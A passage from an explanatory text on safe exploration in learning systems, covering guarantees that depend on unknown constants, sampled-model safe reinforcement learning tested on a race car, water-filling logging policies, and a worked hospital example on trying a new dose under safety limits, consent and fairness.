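| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, later use of the safe region | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states and the other method 674, but a 40 × 40 map has only 1,600 cells, so this comparison is unreliable. They acknowledge that their algorithm expands more cautiously and needs more steps. Taking more steps to save computation suits a rover with a slow processor and plenty of time. It suits a hospital ward less well, because each extra measurement requires another patient and a few more seconds of computing hardly matter.

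### Constants that users cannot know

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler and colleagues objected that the guarantees of SafeOpt and similar methods depend on constants that users cannot know. The proofs for Gaussian processes require an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is. In practice, people often choose the width of the confidence intervals by experience, and the proofs then do not apply.

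In the Mars experiment, for example, Murali and colleagues had to change the Gaussian-process method's settings to reproduce its published results, and they set the multiplier for its intervals to 4.1. The single violation may be due to that choice, to chance or to the terrain, and the experiment can't show which.

One response is to require only L, which Murali and colleagues consider more intuitive to estimate from data than a norm. An engineer may well know how quickly a slope can change from one metre to the next without knowing its norm. But the guarantee still fails if L is too low. Murali and colleagues used an L of 0.08 for both the Mars map and their randomly generated grids. With cells one unit apart, this means assuming that a 29-degree slope never becomes steeper than about 32 degrees in the next cell.

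Yang and colleagues suggest estimating L from a log. The engineers draw many batches of record pairs, find the steepest slope in each batch, fit a distribution to these maxima and take its upper end as L. This allows for slopes somewhat steeper than any in the log, but it assumes that the unrecorded states resemble the recorded ones. For example, a log of gentle braking would give a moderate L, because the tyres never lose their grip in it.

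Yang and colleagues also recommend starting with a high L and lowering it until the program finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. This would have worked in their double integrator, where the region began to grow at L = 1.90 and the true value was 1.73. In general, however, growth shows only that L is low enough to be useful, and the records give only a minimum for the true value, as they did for Khan and colleagues.

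They also reply that the model doesn't have to be right everywhere, as long as its errors make actions look more dangerous than they are. This is correct and weakens the requirement, but people still can't check whether the model meets it in states that the program has never entered.

### Sampled models and a race car

Engineers may not be able to reduce a machine's behaviour to one safety measurement and one L. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a collection of complete models instead, each a possible version of how the machine responds. The program may use a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in every one of them:

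expected cost of π in model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M

Here d is the limit on the expected cost of an episode, and the margin Δ allows for the difference between the real machine and the closest model. The constraint doesn't forbid any particular state, but it applies to every episode during learning as well as to the final policy.

After each episode, the program adjusts the models so that they stay within the confidence intervals from the new data. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet the cost limit and pass through enough uncertain states to provide new information. Exploration ends when no policy meets both conditions. The proof covers only policies that the program can reach through a continuous series of safe changes, so the program may never reach a good policy if doing so would require passing through dangerous ones.

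The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real machine. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of being close for any one measurement, independently of the others. To have a 95 per cent chance of including a close model, the program needs 29 models if it predicts one measurement, about 3,000 if it predicts three, and 3 million if it predicts six. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but with fewer models the evidence for safety comes from the experiments and not from the proof.

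In five simulated training runs on each of two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the limit on harm throughout training. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks. A policy that seems safe in the average model can be dangerous in other models that fit the data equally well.

The team then used a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and must drive around a stack of tyres. The limit applied to the energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. The program trained on recorded drives and then continued learning on the real car. Over three runs, it improved on its starting policy and kept the energy loss within the limit, while the version that used only the average estimate lost more energy in collisions during training.

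The three runs are encouraging evidence that the approach works on real hardware, but they can't rule out a rare failure. The car used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof for Gaussian processes doesn't cover. A toy car can also hit a tyre without much harm, and someone has to put it back at the start after each attempt, whereas a patient can't return to the condition in which treatment began.

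The objection about constants applies here too. The proof requires a known limit on how far the real machine can differ from the starting model, and at least one policy that is safe for every machine within that limit. Vignola and colleagues suggest getting the starting model from recorded data or a simulator and choosing a limit that covers the model's errors. If the simulator has the wrong tyre grip, the limit has to be large enough to include that error, so the engineers must already suspect the error when they choose the limit.

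### Logging policies that keep most of the baseline's value

Online platforms often accept a small average loss to get better data. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, ask how a logging policy should divide its trials if it must keep at least a fraction α of the baseline's expected reward. This requirement must hold for any true average rewards between 0 and 1.

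This requirement sets a minimum for every action:

π_log(a) ≥ α · π_baseline(a)

If the logging policy gave some action less than this minimum, the requirement would fail when that action has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. Once every action has its minimum, the platform can use the remaining share of 1 − α freely.

A common practice is to follow the baseline for a fraction α of the time and choose uniformly at random for the rest. This is safe, but it uses part of the remaining time on actions that already have plenty of records. Zhu and Kveton propose *water-filling*, which gives the remaining time to the rarest action until it is as common as the next rarest, then raises both together, and so on. They prove that no other safe policy gives the rarest action a larger share. In their example, the baseline chooses three actions 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time, and α is 0.8.

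| Logging policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 80% baseline, 20% uniform | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| Safe mixture with the most uniform choice | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |

The rarest action has the widest confidence interval. The common mixture needs 77 per cent more records than water-filling to make that interval equally narrow, and the best mixture needs 27 per cent more. If the baseline always chooses the same action, the best mixture and water-filling are identical.

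Water-filling suits a platform that wants to learn about every action. For a single planned comparison, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, instead choose the logging policy that minimizes

Σ_a ( π_target(a) − π_baseline(a) )² / π_log(a)

with the same minimum for every action. This sum is a stand-in for the variance of the estimated difference between the two policies. Suppose the baseline chooses three actions 40, 10 and 50 per cent of the time, and the target policy chooses them 10, 40 and 50 per cent of the time. The third action contributes equally to both policies, so trying it reveals nothing about which is better. Without a safety limit, the best logging policy never uses it.

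*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, May 2026) studies the related problem of estimating one policy's value. If the platform knows neither the target policy nor the rewards, choosing actions uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error. This is consistent with the result on mixtures, because it applies when there is no minimum reward to maintain, and Zhu and Kveton reach the same answer for that case.

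When the platform knows both, and each reward is 0 or 1, the best logging policy gives each action a share proportional to

π_target(a) · √(chance of success with a)

Suppose a target policy gives half the patients dose A, which has a 70 per cent recovery rate, and half dose D, and suppose we already knew that D's rate was 20 per cent. The best logging policy for estimating the target policy's recovery rate would then give A to 65 per cent of patients and D to 35 per cent, with importance weights correcting for the different shares. Compared with running the target policy itself, this would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 15 per cent, and 53 per cent of patients would recover during the trial instead of 45 per cent.

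But nobody knows D's rate. If it were really 90 per cent, the same 65–35 split would give a variance about 72 per cent higher than running the target policy. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy reward predictions directly always increases the variance, and recommend moving each prediction towards the average over all actions. If D's rate were 20 per cent, the 65–35 split would also break a limit of α = 0.95 by a wide margin, since the clinicians' recovery rate is 71 per cent.

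In their simulation, a platform had 10,000 items, and the target policy chose evenly among the ten best. A logging policy that chose among the ten items with the highest noisy reward estimates needed only 1,000 records to match the accuracy of 100,000 records from uniform choice. However, if that logging policy leaves out one of the target's ten items, the log lacks support for it and the estimate of the target policy's value is biased.

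### Dose D under each limit

Suppose the hospital bans any dose that might have a recovery rate below 50 per cent. Without an assumption about similar doses, the lower bound on D's recovery rate is 0, however many patients recover on the other doses. The ward can therefore never try D, and all it knows about D's recovery rate is that it lies between 0 and 1.

If the hospital assumes that the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per milligram, it can apply the distance rule. Dose B, at 20 milligrams, has a lower bound of 0.614, so the rule allows doses up to about 31 milligrams. That includes C, at 30 milligrams, but not D, at 40. If the ward then gives C to 82 new patients and 75 per cent recover, C's lower bound is 0.60, which is just enough to allow D. But if the drug becomes toxic above 30 milligrams and D's true recovery rate is 20 per cent, none of these records would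 show it. The ward would follow the rule at every stage and still break the ban with the first patient on D.

A limit on average loss allows the ward to try D immediately. Let V be the baseline's recovery rate and l the lowest rate that D might have. If the ward takes the patients for D in equal proportion from all its current treatments, it may give D to a share x of patients with

x ≤ (1 − α) · V / (V − l)

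With α = 0.95 and l = 0, this share is 5 per cent, or 50 patients out of 1,000. On average, about 35 of these 50 would recover under current treatment, so the trial causes at most about 35 extra failures on average. The interval for D then has a half-width of 0.19.

The 5 per cent need not all go to D. In this table, every logging policy meets the same limit.

| How the ward explores | Patients on D, out of 1,000 | Half-width for D |
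|---|---|---|
| 95% current practice, 5% uniform | about 13 | 0.38 |
| Safe mixture with the most uniform choice | about 17 | 0.33 |
| Water-filling | about 27 | 0.26 |
| All exploration on D | 50 | 0.19 |

Water-filling raises C and D to the same level because both have hardly any records. If the ward only wants to compare giving everyone D with current practice, Wan and colleagues' method assigns the whole 5 per cent to D.

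Fifty patients on D are enough to detect a very low recovery rate but not a modest improvement. If 40 of them recover, D's true recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.99, so D might be worse than A or much better than B. Reducing the interval's half-width to 0.05 would take about 738 patients on D. If 5 per cent of patients receive D, the ward would have to admit nearly 15,000 to reach that number.

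The ward can speed this up by recalculating the limit as results arrive. Zhu and Kveton show that known ranges for the rewards can relax the safety requirement. After 40 recoveries in 50 patients, the lower bound l is 0.61. With 0.75 as a cautious upper bound for V, the ward may give D to about 27 per cent of the next group. The assumption of one percentage point per milligram would allow about 11 per cent from the start, since it puts l at 0.41. But if that assumption is wrong, more than twice as many patients receive a dose that may not work.

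### Consent and fairness to the fifty patients

A limit of α = 0.95 means that the ward as a whole loses at most 5 per cent of its expected recoveries, but the chance of recovery for a patient on D could fall from 71 per cent to zero. The other 950 patients keep their usual treatment and face none of this risk. Raising α reduces the number of patients given D but not the risk to each of them.

This is why the patients' consent matters even when the ward meets its limit. The doctors would have to tell them that nobody has received this dose, that its effect can't be estimated from the log, and that they can refuse and still get the usual treatment. A patient in septic shock may be unable to decide, in which case someone else has to decide for them.

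Consent also changes what the ward can learn. If 400 of the 1,000 patients agree, the ward can draw its 50 from them at random, so each has a 12.5 per cent chance of receiving D. It should compare these 50 with the other 350 who agreed, because patients who refuse may differ in how ill they are. The result applies to patients like those who agreed, and extending it to those who refused requires another assumption.

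The formulas set the number of patients on D but not who they are. The ward could meet the limit while choosing all 50 from its poorest patients, or from those least able to object. Choosing at random from all eligible patients spreads the risk more fairly, although later patients still get most of the benefit.

The doctors also have a duty to the fifty patients to end the trial early if D goes badly. If none of the first ten recover, the upper bound on D's recovery rate is 0.43, well below the rate for current treatment. Stopping then would reduce the expected extra failures from 35 to about seven. The doctors should plan such checks in advance, because each additional look at the results is another chance to stop by mistake.

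Fair treatment can also conflict with learning. If the doctors suspect that D damages the kidneys, they have good reason to exclude patients with kidney disease. The trial then produces no records for those patients. D's recovery rate for them could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, unless the doctors assume that these patients respond like the others.
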